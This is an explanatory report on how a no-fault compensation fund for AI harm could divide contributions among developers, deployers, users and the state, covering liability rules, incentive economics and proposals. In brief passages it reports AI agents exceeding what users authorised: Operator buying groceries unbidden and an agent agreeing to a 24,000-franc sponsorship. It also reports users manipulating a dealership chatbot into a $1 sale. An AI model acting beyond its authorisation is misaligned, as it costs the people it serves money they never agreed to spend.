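# Who Should Pay Into a No-Fault Fund for AI Harm: Dividing Contributions Among Developers, Deployers and Users

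## What a no-fault AI fund is and who could be made to pay

A no-fault fund compensates people for a defined kind of harm without requiring proof of fault. Governments have set up such funds for activities that benefit many people and injure a few, such as vaccination, oil shipping and road traffic. New Zealand has the broadest public scheme, which since 1974 has covered almost every kind of accidental personal injury. In exchange, injured people lost the right to sue for compensatory damages. *Who Foots the Bill?* (Ha-Chi Tran, 2025) notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, no-fault schemes for vaccine injuries grew from 28 national programmes in December 2019 to programmes in more than 130 countries within two years.

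Lawyers and policy researchers have proposed similar funds for harm from artificial intelligence (AI), but no such fund is operating as of December 2026. Broader schemes may still pay for some AI harm. New Zealand's scheme covers accidents whatever their cause, so it would presumably pay a pedestrian hit by a driverless car.

A no-fault fund pays compensation without a finding of fault, so no court ruling determines who bears the cost. The fund's designer must decide beforehand who pays in and how much each party owes. A party's contribution is the amount it must pay in, whether that amount is labelled a levy, a tax or a premium. The contribution base is the quantity used to calculate contributions. Vaccine funds can use doses, and oil-spill funds use tonnes of oil. For AI, the candidates include revenue and the volume of text that models process.

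### How a fund differs from a lawsuit and from insurance

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that two drugs are safe together, and she ends up in hospital. To win a negligence claim, she must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. American lawyers often express reasonable care through the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden, B, was smaller than P × L, where P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. If an automatic check for drug interactions would have cost $1 million a year, and skipping it created a 2 per cent yearly chance of a $100 million loss, then P × L is $2 million and the company was negligent. If the check would have cost $3 million a year, the patient would recover nothing for the same injury.

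Courts in most fields of law confine liability to harm that the defendant could have foreseen, but Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, argued that some machine-learning systems fail in ways nobody could have foreseen. They also proposed changing the Hand formula in the industry's favour by adding the social value of AI innovation, U, to the company's side, so that negligence requires P × L > B + U. With U at $1.5 million, leaving out the $1 million check would no longer be negligent. More victims would then lose in court and depend on the terms of any backup fund.

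Under strict liability, whoever carries on a dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. The patient must still find the right defendant, prove causation and hope that the defendant has the money. Tran doubts that this works well for AI because data suppliers, model builders, product companies and users can each follow the rules and still cause harm together, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Legislators have struggled with this too. The European Commission proposed a directive to ease the burden of proof in AI cases, then withdrew it in February 2025. But Tran concedes that existing liability rules have not demonstrably held back innovation or produced cases that call for immediate reform, so the argument for a fund is largely precautionary.

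Victims don't have to find a defendant to claim from a no-fault fund. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), written for the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the fund's administrators need only verify that harm occurred and that it belongs to a covered category. This makes causation easier to handle, but someone still has to connect the injury to an AI system. For example, a drug reaction in a patient who was already ill could have several explanations.

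Ordinary insurance differs from a fund in whom it protects. A company buys liability insurance to protect itself, and its insurer pays the victim only when the company is legally liable, so a claim that fails in court generally fails with the insurer too. Health or travel insurance pays without anyone's fault, but only to people who have cover. A fund collects contributions because the law demands them and pays strangers who never signed anything. (A mutual insurer owned by AI companies would borrow features of both.)

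Erdélyi and Erdélyi observe that no-fault schemes tend to encourage carelessness and, because their money is limited, often pay only part of a victim's loss. A fund can reduce carelessness through recourse, its right to recover what it paid from the party responsible. But recourse brings back some of the inquiry into causes that the fund was meant to avoid, along with its delay and expense.

Funds also differ in what they leave to the courts. New Zealand's scheme replaces lawsuits for personal injury. People who chose to claim from the fund that the US Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 waived their right to sue when they filed. Other funds supplement lawsuits. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the responsible party cannot or will not, and then pursues that party for the money. No-fault motor insurance, which Haykel counts in twelve US states, combines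 the two approaches. Insurers pay for ordinary injuries regardless of blame, and people with severe injuries can still sue.

Whether a fund replaces lawsuits or only supplements them matters to the companies that pay in about as much as the size of their contribution. If the fund replaces lawsuits, contributors are released from them, so even a high contribution may be a good bargain. Contributors to a supplementary fund can still be sued, although the fund's total bill should be smaller because it covers only what the courts leave unpaid.

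### Who does what in the supply chain

The health chatbot resembles a case that Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, uses to show how AI products cross borders. A firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical advice chatbot on a model that an American company has released openly, such as a version of Meta's Llama. If the chatbot gives wrong health information, the local firm's liability is relatively clear, but the American company's is unsettled.

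The American company is the developer, an organisation that trains or substantially retrains an AI model. Its model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The local firm is the deployer, which builds the model into a product or service and offers or operates it. If the firm has no suitable computers, it may rent access from a host, a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access to it, whoever trained the model. A user is any person or business that uses the finished product, so both the patient and a clinic that gives the chatbot to its patients are users. One company can fill several roles. A firm that trains a model and sells a chatbot built on it is both developer and deployer.

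Developers can prevent harm most widely, because fixing a model improves every product built on it. They choose the training data, can test the model for dangerous medical advice before release, and can train it to send people with serious symptoms to a doctor. They have less control once the weights are public, because they can publish a corrected version but cannot replace the copies that others are already running. Developers also know little about the setting where the model is used. The American company may have done hardly any tests in the language the patients speak.

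The deployer knows the setting, and can connect the chatbot to a checked database of drug interactions, restrict the topics it answers, pass urgent cases to a nurse and read the logs for errors. Real incidents show that these choices matter. In December 2023 users persuaded a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a vehicle worth about $70,000 for $1. Haykel attributes the failure to the product's design, saying the product was essentially ChatGPT with minimal adaptation to selling cars. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal found the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

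A company that hosts a model can filter requests, keep records and cut off customers who misuse the model. But it often does not know what a customer's product is for, so it would have trouble telling a risky medical answer from a harmless one. Patients who use the product can describe their symptoms accurately, heed warnings and ask a pharmacist, but they cannot inspect the model. A clinic can do more, for instance by having staff review the answers.

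Some failures involve more than one party. In February 2025 a Washington Post journalist logged OpenAI's agent Operator into his grocery account and gave it access to his payment details. It then spent $31.43 on eggs without his authorisation. OpenAI had built a safeguard against this kind of purchase, but it failed. Only OpenAI could have fixed it, though the journalist could have withheld the login.

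The deployer can probably prevent the drug-interaction error most cheaply, by adding a database lookup. But if the underlying model generates false dosages in every product that uses it, the developer has the cheapest remedy. Charging whoever controls the risk may therefore mean charging different parties for different kinds of harm.

### Whom the published proposals would charge

Erdélyi and Erdélyi would charge only the AI industry, unless a special policy reason justified using public money or contributions from users, because they want the fund to influence the industry's behaviour. They model it on deposit guarantee schemes, which banks pay into so that savers get their money back when a bank fails. Each sector would have its own AI guarantee scheme. Companies would have to join, pay in before any harm occurred, and pay more if their risk was higher. Erdélyi and Erdélyi name AI innovators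 and manufacturers as the participants but give no rule for dividing a bill between the company that trained a model and the company that built a product on it. They also suggest basing contributions partly on the awards that victims could expect from litigation, but the scheme exists largely for claims that courts cannot readily decide, so there would be few awards to estimate from.

A 2024 design for the European Union is more exact about who pays. It takes its payers from the EU's AI Act, on the reasoning that whoever must ensure that a system meets the Act's safety requirements has real influence over its risks. For a high-risk system that party is the provider, roughly the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. If the provider is outside the EU, the distributor contributes instead, since it has to check the system before bringing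 it to market. If the health chatbot counted as high-risk, the firm that put its name on it would pay. That firm is the deployer in the terms used here, though many people would expect the developer to pay. The developer of the underlying model would pay only for high-risk systems that it marketed itself.

Users would contribute under a plan by the legal scholar Pearl for self-driving cars in the United States, which Erdélyi and Erdélyi discuss at length. A tax on each sale would finance her fund, and sellers and buyers would share the tax because both benefit from the technology. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, would run the fund. Manufacturers could choose whether to join, but those that did would have to pay their share of the tax, share data and take part in programmes to improve their designs. Voluntary membership risks adverse selection.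 Haykel describes how developers with the safest systems would leave an AI fund to avoid subsidising riskier competitors. The fund would be left with the members with the worst records, and either its contributions would be unsustainable or its awards inadequate. Pearl's plan gives manufacturers a reason to stay, since victims who accept an award give up their right to sue.

The case for charging buyers rests on their benefit from the product rather than their control over its risk. The buyer of a self-driving car gains from it but can do little about its software. A manufacturer can be charged on either ground, because it both benefits from the car and controls the risk.

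Tran would have the state pay for harm in regulatory sandboxes, where firms test new products on real customers under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed. Tran argues that the state helps create the risk by designing the sandbox and supervising the tests, so it should help compensate for it. Public money would also protect small firms, especially in poorer countries, from liabilities that could ruin them. Currently, however, providers in the EU's sandboxes remain fully liable to third parties, and Utah's law exempts the state from liability for losses arising from a company's participation in its AI learning laboratory. Tran models the scheme on vaccine injury programmes, but the American one, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s, is funded by industry, according to Haykel, which makes it a better precedent for paying without fault than for using public money.

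Tran is more cautious about public money in other papers. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) leaves to future research how government and industry should divide the costs and whether a fund should replace lawsuits or supplement them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* raises the main objection to state funding, which is that the public would bear the losses while companies kept the profits. On that view, full public funding is defensible mainly where governments are deeply involved in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. That might include a chatbot being tested in a sandbox, but the case is weaker for one on ordinary commercial sale. Tran's sandbox proposal would nevertheless continue to cover products after they left the sandbox.

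The same paper explains why it is hard to pick a single private payer instead. Nuclear law can direct every claim to the reactor operator because operators are large and capital-intensive, but many companies that build on AI models are small. Tran considers it nearly infeasible in practice to find one right place to put liability.

Haykel's report for Americans for Responsible Innovation deals with AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, and draws mainly on industry-funded precedents. It does not set shares for developers and deployers. Haykel worries most about the lack of actuarial data, the records of past losses that insurers use to set prices. Without these data, a fund may collect too little to pay its claims, or so much that it burdens the industry needlessly. He suggests that the federal government set up an incident reporting programme to gather them, and that policymakers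 try small pilots, such as a fund for unauthorised transactions by financial agents above a minimum amount. Such a pilot would have an identifiable group of payers and easily measured losses, which a general AI fund could not count on at the start.

South Africa's government came closest to making a fund official policy. The Government Gazette's *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) went out for public comment on 10 April 2026. According to Polity's *Draft National AI Policy* (2026), the bodies it contemplated included an AI insurance superfund for individuals and entities harmed by AI-driven outcomes. The superfund's model was the country's Road Accident Fund, which uses a levy on fuel to pay people injured in road crashes. Daily Maverick (2026) described the superfund as a state-backed safety net for harm that is hard to trace to one developer, and found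 that the draft gave little detail about it. If the government also copied the Road Accident Fund's financing, the levy would fall on the use of AI, and users would pay it as drivers pay the fuel levy.

The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April after an internal inquiry confirmed that its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, as SAnews reported in *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), and a notice dated 12 June withdrew the document "in its entirety", according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). A new version is not due before March 2027 and will stay confidential until Cabinet approves it for comment, according to Whitehead's *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027,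 Official Says* (2026). It is not known whether the new version will include the superfund.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Harm covered | Effect on lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | AI industry, sector by sector | Losses that are unforeseeable, or too costly or uncertain to litigate | Victim waives suit on accepting an award |
| Pearl's fund for self-driving cars | Sellers and buyers | Injury and death | Victim waives suit on accepting an award |
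| EU design of 2024 | Provider, or distributor if the provider is abroad | Physical and mental injury from high-risk systems | Property claims stay in court; recourse possible |
| Tran, sandbox scheme | The state | Harm from products tested in sandboxes | Runs beside strict liability |
| Haykel | Industry, with no fixed shares | Listed categories of harm from AI agents | Suggests hybrids that keep some liability |
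| South Africa's superfund (withdrawn) | Undecided, with state backing | Harm where liability is hard to trace | Undecided |

### The alternative: making frontier developers liable

Legislators could instead leave compensation to the courts and decide who is liable. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US state legislatures, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed it in 2026. Harm is catastrophic under the bill if it involves at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A frontier developer is a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations and controls a model capable of catastrophic harm. Each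 state could adjust the computing threshold.

Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one frontier developer that had contributed to the model. That developer could then recover shares from the others according to how far each had caused the harm. Deployers, hosts and end users that are independent of the developer would owe nothing under the bill, although other laws would still apply to them. The bill would void contracts that oblige a customer to cover the developer's liability because, according to its findings, developers use them to move the cost onto businesses that have limited ability to test or safeguard the models they buy. The bill would not stop a developer from recovering the cost through higher prices. The part of a charge recovered this way is known as pass-through.

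The hospitalised patient would get nothing under this bill, since a single drug reaction falls far below its thresholds. Her position would change if the developer's models, across all the products built on them, caused 100 deaths within twelve months, because the bill counts cumulative harm, but she would still have to sue. The bill neither creates a fund nor requires developers to insure, so a developer that went bankrupt after a disaster would leave its victims with little. The bill's rationale for charging only developers is also based on catastrophes, where no deployer could absorb the loss. It is weaker for ordinary errors, which a deployer can often prevent more cheaply.

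### An invented fund

The arithmetic of each rule is easier to compare using one example. Suppose a fund for AI harm must raise $300 million in a year, and two developers and two deployers make up the industry. Deployer H sells health services and Deployer C sells customer service. High-risk revenue comes from uses, such as medical advice, in which an error can seriously injure someone. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, usually a short word or part of a longer one, and the token counts measure how much text each developer's models handled that year.

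| Party | AI revenue | High-risk part | Tokens served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $10 billion | $2 billion | 600 trillion |
| Developer B | $10 billion | $4 billion | 900 trillion |
| Deployer H | $4 billion | $4 billion | not applicable |
| Deployer C | $6 billion | none | not applicable |

If every contributor pays the same percentage of its revenue, the amount each pays depends only on which parties the law names. If developers alone contribute, the rate is 1.5 per cent, and A and B pay $150 million each. If deployers alone contribute, the rate is 3 per cent, and H pays $120 million and C $180 million. If all four contribute, the rate is 1 per cent, and A and B pay $100 million each, H $40 million and C $60 million. Charging all four counts some revenue twice, because H and C pay part of their revenue to A and B to use their models. Whenever deployers contribute, C pays 50 per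 cent more than H, although all of H's revenue comes from high-risk uses and none of C's does.

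## Testing whether a division of costs encourages safety

A designer can test whether a rule encourages safety by calculating how much a party's own contribution falls when that party prevents a dollar of harm. This amount is the party's marginal saving. A party that saves the full dollar gains from every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, while one that saves only ten cents loses money on any precaution that costs more than a tenth of that harm. The total size of a contribution is little guide to whether a company will become safer, since a company that owes a fixed $100 million a year owes the same sum whether its products injure ten people or ten thousand.

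Suppose all four companies in the invented fund pay the same percentage of revenue, and the fund resets the percentage each year to cover its bill. Developer A pays a third of the bill, so it would save 33 cents for each dollar of harm it prevented. Deployer H would save 13 cents, and Deployer C would save 20 cents. If the law charged developers alone, A would save 50 cents and H would save nothing. If the law fixed the rate at 1 per cent regardless of the year's claims, no company would save anything by preventing harm.

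The test covers only money that passes through the fund. A company with dangerous products also loses customers and attracts regulators, and it still faces lawsuits if the fund supplements them. A marginal saving of zero is therefore most worrying when the fund replaces lawsuits, because contributions then have to provide the incentive for safety that lawsuits used to provide.

### Care and activity level

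Economists of accident law, following Steven Shavell, distinguish care (how safely a party does something) from activity level (how much of it the party does). For the health chatbot, checking each answer against a database of drug interactions is care, and the number of patients it advises is the activity level. Even a careful chatbot makes some errors, so doubling the number of patients will roughly double the harm.

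Negligence law is better at controlling how carefully a company acts than how much it does. A company that takes every precaution the Hand formula requires pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider them when deciding how far to expand. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too. A no-fault fund can work like strict liability in this respect, but only if a company's contributions rise with the harm its activity causes.

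A levy can also charge a company the right amount for selling more without rewarding it for taking more care. Suppose, for simplicity, that all $300 million of harm in the invented fund comes from Deployer H's $4 billion of sales, or 7.5 cents of harm per dollar sold. An extra $100 million of sales then brings $7.5 million of harm, but under a fixed levy of 1 per cent H pays only $1 million more. Deployer C also pays $1 million more for an extra $100 million of customer service that injures nobody. A fixed levy of 7.5 per cent on health sales alone would charge H the right amount for expanding. But H would still save nothing on the levy by installing a better drug check, because the levy depends on its sales, not on its injuries.

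Discouraging the use of a product can increase harm when the product itself prevents harm. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, point out that lower liability costs could reduce accidents by making medicines, safety equipment and medical services cheaper. Similarly, a heavy charge on the chatbot could leave patients less safe if they would otherwise get worse advice or none.

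### How pooling weakens the incentive

If ten companies split a fund's bill equally, each saves ten cents for every dollar of harm it prevents. If one of them spent $1 million on a safety check that prevented $5 million of harm, the bill would fall by $5 million and each company's contribution by $500,000. That company would be $500,000 worse off, while each of the other nine would be $500,000 better off. With a hundred equal contributors, a company would save one cent for every dollar of harm it prevented.

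If all ten companies bought such a check, harm would fall by $50 million, and each company would spend $1 million and save $5 million. Yet each company is $500,000 better off without the check, whatever the others do, which economists call free riding. Dividing the bill unequally does not remove the problem, because raising one company's share lowers someone else's.

### Holmstrom's theorem

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed how general the problem is. He studied teams whose members each bear the cost of their own effort and divide what they jointly produce. If the payments always add up to exactly what the team produced, no way of dividing it leads everyone to put in the right effort. A fund has the same structure, with prevented harm in place of output and the contributors dividing the saving.

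Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, prove the theorem for any balanced sharing rule, including those whose percentages change with the total. For a fund, the argument runs as follows.

1. Let L be the year's harm and sⱼ(L) the contribution of party j. The budget balances, so the contributions of all n parties add up to L.
2. Suppose every party takes exactly the right amount of care. The last dollar that each spends on safety then prevents one dollar of harm, since otherwise it would be worth spending more or less.
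3. Party j considers cutting its safety spending by a small amount, ε. Harm would rise by about ε. The party keeps up its spending only if its contribution would rise by at least as much as it saves, so sⱼ(L + ε) − sⱼ(L) must be at least ε.
4. The same must hold for every party. Adding up all n conditions, total contributions must rise by at least n × ε.
5. But total contributions equal total harm, which rose by only ε. With two or more parties, the conditions cannot all hold.

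Each party needs to face the whole of the last dollar of harm, and a balanced fund has only one dollar to charge.

A similar conflict can arise with all-or-nothing measures. Suppose a developer can spend $15 million on a test that prevents $30 million of expected harm, and a deployer can spend $12 million on monitoring that prevents $20 million. Together, the two measures produce a net gain of $23 million. The developer runs the test only if it bears at least 50 per cent of the loss ($15 million of $30 million), and the deployer monitors only if it bears at least 60 per cent ($12 million of $20 million). These shares add up to 110 per cent, so no fixed split secures both measures. The table is based on the assumption that a party goes ahead if it would exactly break even.

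| Developer's share / deployer's share | Developer saves by testing (cost $15m) | Deployer saves by monitoring (cost $12m) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | $30m | $0 | Testing only |
| 60 / 40 | $18m | $8m | Testing only |
| 50 / 50 | $15m | $10m | Testing only |
| 45 / 55 | $13.5m | $11m | Neither |
| 40 / 60 | $12m | $12m | Monitoring only |
| 0 / 100 | $0 | $20m | Monitoring only |

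A 45/55 compromise gives the worst result, because each party's share is too small to make it act and $50 million of preventable harm occurs. If one fixed split is the designer's only tool, the developer should bear at least half, since the test produces a net gain of $15 million and the monitoring only $8 million.

A balanced budget can secure some pairs of measures. If monitoring cost $8 million instead of $12 million, the deployer would need a share of only 40 per cent, and any split that gave the developer between 50 and 60 per cent would secure both measures. Companies will still take cheap precautions with large benefits when they bear only part of the cost of the harm. The measures that a balanced fund fails to encourage are those whose cost is close to the harm they prevent, and there will always be some of these where a company can adjust its safety spending dollar by dollar.

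### Charging more than the fund pays out

Holmstrom's remedy is to bring in an outsider so that the budget need not balance. In the example, the fund could charge the developer 50 cents and the deployer 60 cents for each dollar of harm. Both would act, and the fund would collect $1.10 for every dollar it paid to victims. To make both parties take every precaution worth its cost, the fund would have to charge each the full dollar, collecting twice what it paid out.

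The surplus has to go to someone whose behaviour doesn't affect safety, such as the national treasury. Refunding it in proportion to each year's contributions would cancel the extra charge, but a fixed refund would not. If the fund expects $100 million of harm once both measures are in place, it can collect 110 per cent of actual harm and return $10 million every year regardless. It then breaks even on average, and the charges for each extra dollar of harm stay at 50 and 60 cents. The fund would have $10 million left over in a year with $200 million of harm and be $10 million short in a year without harm, so it needs a reserve or government backing.

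Overcharging also creates bad incentives. The two companies together save $1.10 for every dollar of claims that never reaches the fund, so they gain by settling quietly with victims or making claims difficult to file. Whoever receives the surplus also profits from accidents, which is a conflict of interest if the recipient is the government that regulates the industry.

The remedy is also less reliable when the parties fear large losses. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that Holmstrom's unbalanced contract works for members who care only about their average payoff but does not generally work for members who dislike risk. For them, a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a bad result, can get members to make the right effort in more cases than any other balanced contract. A legislature seems very unlikely to adopt this for an AI fund, since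 careful companies would face ruinous charges for an error that might not be theirs.

### Paying for what the fund can see

The theorem applies when the fund can observe only the total harm. If it can verify that a company took a precaution, it can reward the precaution directly. At a 40/60 split, the developer's test costs $15 million and saves it $12 million, so a discount of just over $3 million makes the test worthwhile. The deployer already breaks even on monitoring, so a token discount would make monitoring worthwhile too. Together, the discounts would total less than $4 million and prevent $50 million of harm.

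The designer also has to decide who pays for the discount. If the fund splits that cost 40/60 like its other costs, the developer pays back 40 cents of every dollar it receives, so the discount must exceed $5 million to leave the developer with the $3 million it needs. Charging the discount to the deployer alone avoids this, and the deployer still saves much more than it pays, because the developer's test cuts the deployer's contribution by $18 million.

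All of this depends on checking, through inspections and experience rating, that the test took place and was a good one. A developer can pass a standard checklist that prevents very little harm, and once it has the discount, it gains less from looking for a better test.

The fund could also measure results in more detail. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that, apart from special cases, a balanced budget can produce efficient behaviour if there are enough separate measures of outcome. When each of n parties makes one decision about care, the number of measures must exceed n/(n − 1), so two parties need three measures and ten need only two. A fund for medical chatbots might count drug-interaction errors, false dosages and late referrals separately, since a developer's lapse and a deployer's lapse would produce them in different proportions. Injury counts also vary by chance, so small differences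 in these proportions would be weak evidence.

For AI agents, interaction logs offer a more direct method. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts use them to find the point where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. In one case Yao discusses, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the approach to the organisers but not the payment. A fund that could read such a log could assign the loss to the agent's design instead of spreading it over the industry. However, Yao concedes that ordinary language about what a user authorised can support either reading. Reviewing logs for thousands of small claims would also be slow and costly.

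### Contracts between developer and deployer

Developers and deployers do business with each other, so they can also solve the problem by agreement. At the 40/60 split, the developer would lose $3 million by running the test, while the deployer would save $18 million. Both would therefore be better off if the deployer paid the developer between $3 million and $18 million, provided the contract made the payment conditional on the test.

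The same thing happens if the law puts the whole loss on the developer. The developer runs the test for its own benefit. It also gains $20 million if the deployer monitors, so it can offer the deployer between $12 million and $20 million to do so. The economist Ronald Coase observed that when parties can bargain without cost, they will reach the efficient result whichever of them the law makes pay. The law then affects only who pays whom, and prices may adjust to offset even that. A deployer that must pay $20 million more into the fund will offer up to $20 million less for the model.

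A contract that only changes the percentages cannot achieve this, since the new percentages also add up to 100. The contract has to reward the precaution itself, so the deployer must verify that the developer ran the test. Companies with a long relationship can use bonuses instead. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) notes that bonuses can be self-enforcing in repeated dealings when effort is the only problem. The deployer pays the bonus because it wants the developer's cooperation next year, and the developer runs the test because it wants the bonus.

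Bargaining becomes much harder with many parties. If a thousand deployers share the $18 million saving equally, the developer's $15 million test saves each of them only $18,000. Each would prefer that the other 999 paid for the test, so no single deployer will negotiate over it.

Unequal bargaining power may stop companies from correcting a bad division by contract. A small deployer that accepts a large developer's standard terms is unlikely to persuade the developer to take over part of its contribution. But a large developer can write terms that make its customers reimburse whatever it pays into the fund. A legal split that might be 50/50 would then be 0/100 in practice, and the developer's marginal saving would fall from 50 cents to nothing. The Future of Life Institute's model bill voids such terms for the liability it creates, and a fund would need a similar rule to preserve its legal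 division. The rule should still allow payments for specific safety work, because contracts for that work encourage safety.

Insolvency also undermines bargaining. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, modelled agents who work in sequence on a project and can lose only a limited amount. The Coase theorem fails under these conditions, and the division between the agents becomes an important tool for the scheme's designer.

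Suppose a deployer with $8 million in assets faces a 10 per cent chance of owing $100 million after an accident. A precaution costing $1 million would halve that chance and so prevent $5 million of expected loss. But the deployer can't lose more than $8 million, so the precaution saves it only $400,000 and it has no financial reason to take it. A contract in which this deployer promises to cover the developer's contribution is worth little for the same reason. The fund's designer can address this problem by collecting money before accidents happen or by charging the party that will still be solvent afterwards.

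### Dividing a joint loss fairly

A designer may also want a division that contributors accept as fair. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, proposed using the Shapley value, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula for dividing what a group produces together. To apply it, the fund estimates how much harm each party, and each combination of parties, would have caused without the others. It then charges each party the harm that party adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

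Suppose a developer's faulty model would have caused $40 million of harm alone, a deployer's missing safeguards would have caused $20 million alone, and together they caused $100 million. If the developer is counted first, it pays $40 million and the deployer pays the remaining $60 million. If the deployer is counted first, it pays $20 million and the developer pays $80 million. Averaging the two orders gives $60 million for the developer and $40 million for the deployer.

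Neither party has an obvious complaint about this result, since each pays for at least the harm it would have caused alone and no more than the harm it added. *Responsibility for Cartel Damages* (Napel and Welter, 2022) applies the formula to price-fixing and lists further conditions of fairness that lead to it. For example, firms with identical effects on the harm should pay the same, and the result should not depend on whether a court handles several damages separately or together. The second of these conditions would suit a fund, which could divide costs claim by claim or on the year's total.

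Courts sometimes reason in this way without using the formula. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, discuss the English case *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, whose leg was vulnerable after childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly maintained forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The Court of Appeal put the damages at £53,945 for the fall and £112,008 for the amputation. Only the bank was responsible for the fall, but both had contributed to the amputation, because without the fall she would not have been in the hospital's care. The court assigned 25 per cent of the amputation damages to the bank and 75 per cent to the hospital trust, so the bank bore £81,947 in total and the trust £84,006. The basic Shapley value would have split the amputation damages equally, leaving the bank with £109,949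 and the trust with £56,004. The court gave more weight to the party more at fault, and Ferey and Dehez show that a division weighted in this way stays within the same fair limits.

The Shapley value can nevertheless fail the test for safety. For example, a medical error might pass through three parties. The developer's model causes $30 million of harm, the deployer's missing check adds $40 million, and a group of clinics adds another $30 million by ignoring warnings. The formula for harm that builds up in sequence divides the harm added at each stage equally among the parties up to that stage. The developer pays 30 + 20 + 10 = $60 million, the deployer 20 + 10 = $30 million and the clinics $10 million. The clinics therefore save only 33 cents for each dollar of harm they prevent. They would refuse to buy a $12 million warning system that prevented all $30 million of the harm they add, because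 it would save them only $10 million.

The designer could also stay within the fair limits by making the clinics and the deployer each pay for everything they added. The clinics would then buy the system. But the developer would owe only $30 million, so it would turn down a $50 million fix that would have prevented the entire $100 million loss. It would have accepted that fix when its contribution was $60 million. Because fair shares add up to the loss, rewarding one party's care more fully leaves less to reward another's. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge this conflict. In an accident with an initial loss of $40 million and an aggravation of $60 million, good incentives might require $100 million from the first party and $60 million from the second, a total of $160 million for a $100 million loss. They suggest choosing the fair division with the best effect on behaviour.

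The conflict disappears when harms are separate and traceable. In the earlier example, skipping the test causes $30 million of harm and skipping the monitoring causes $20 million. If the fund can trace each injury to its source, each party pays for exactly the harm it caused under the Shapley value, and both take their precautions. But if the fund calculates the shares once and fixes them at 60 and 40 per cent, the deployer stops monitoring. Tracing also becomes laborious as the number of parties grows. With ten parties, the fund would have to estimate the harm from each of 1,023 combinations unless the accident followed a simple sequence. The method therefore suits a few large incidents better than thousands of small claims.

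### Evidence from no-fault motor insurance

The best evidence on whether people become less careful under a no-fault scheme comes from motor insurance. Sixteen US states had adopted no-fault laws by 1975. Because these laws restrict lawsuits over minor injuries, drivers who cause such injuries avoid much of the cost. Drivers still have strong reasons to be careful, since they risk their own lives and can lose their licences, so the effect on road deaths is hard to predict.

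Early studies disagreed about whether no-fault car insurance laws increased traffic deaths. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) reports that Landes concluded in 1982 that the laws had increased deaths, but Zador and Lund reran her analysis in 1986 with data from more years and found the opposite. Two other studies found no significant effect. The effect was hard to isolate partly because most states introduced compulsory insurance along with no-fault, and compulsory insurance can itself make drivers less careful.

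To separate the effects of the two policies, Cohen and Dehejia compared places and years with no-fault laws to those with only compulsory insurance, using data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for national changes from year to year. No-fault laws raised deaths by about 6 per cent, which would mean an extra 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationally. Deaths were also higher where the law set a higher threshold for suing. When they used only the four-year window around each law's adoption, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant, though the sample was also much smaller.

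They also found that insurance by itself affected safety. Each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers went with about 2 per cent more deaths. This held when they controlled for miles driven, which suggests that newly insured drivers took less care and didn't just drive more. *On the road again*, a later study of US states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where states had raised the minimum cover that drivers must buy.

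States choose their own laws, and those with many accidents may be more likely to choose no-fault. *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) allowed for this in a study of all states from 1968 to 1994 and also found that no-fault increased deaths. An earlier version, described by Knowledge at Wharton, used data for 1982 to 1994 and estimated that fatality rates were between 5.5 and 9.9 per cent higher under no-fault than they would have been under ordinary liability. Before adjustment, the fatal accident rate was about 15 per cent lower in no-fault states, but states that kept ordinary liability had more speeding, more drinking, more driving on dangerous rural roads and poorer emergency services. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for those differences.

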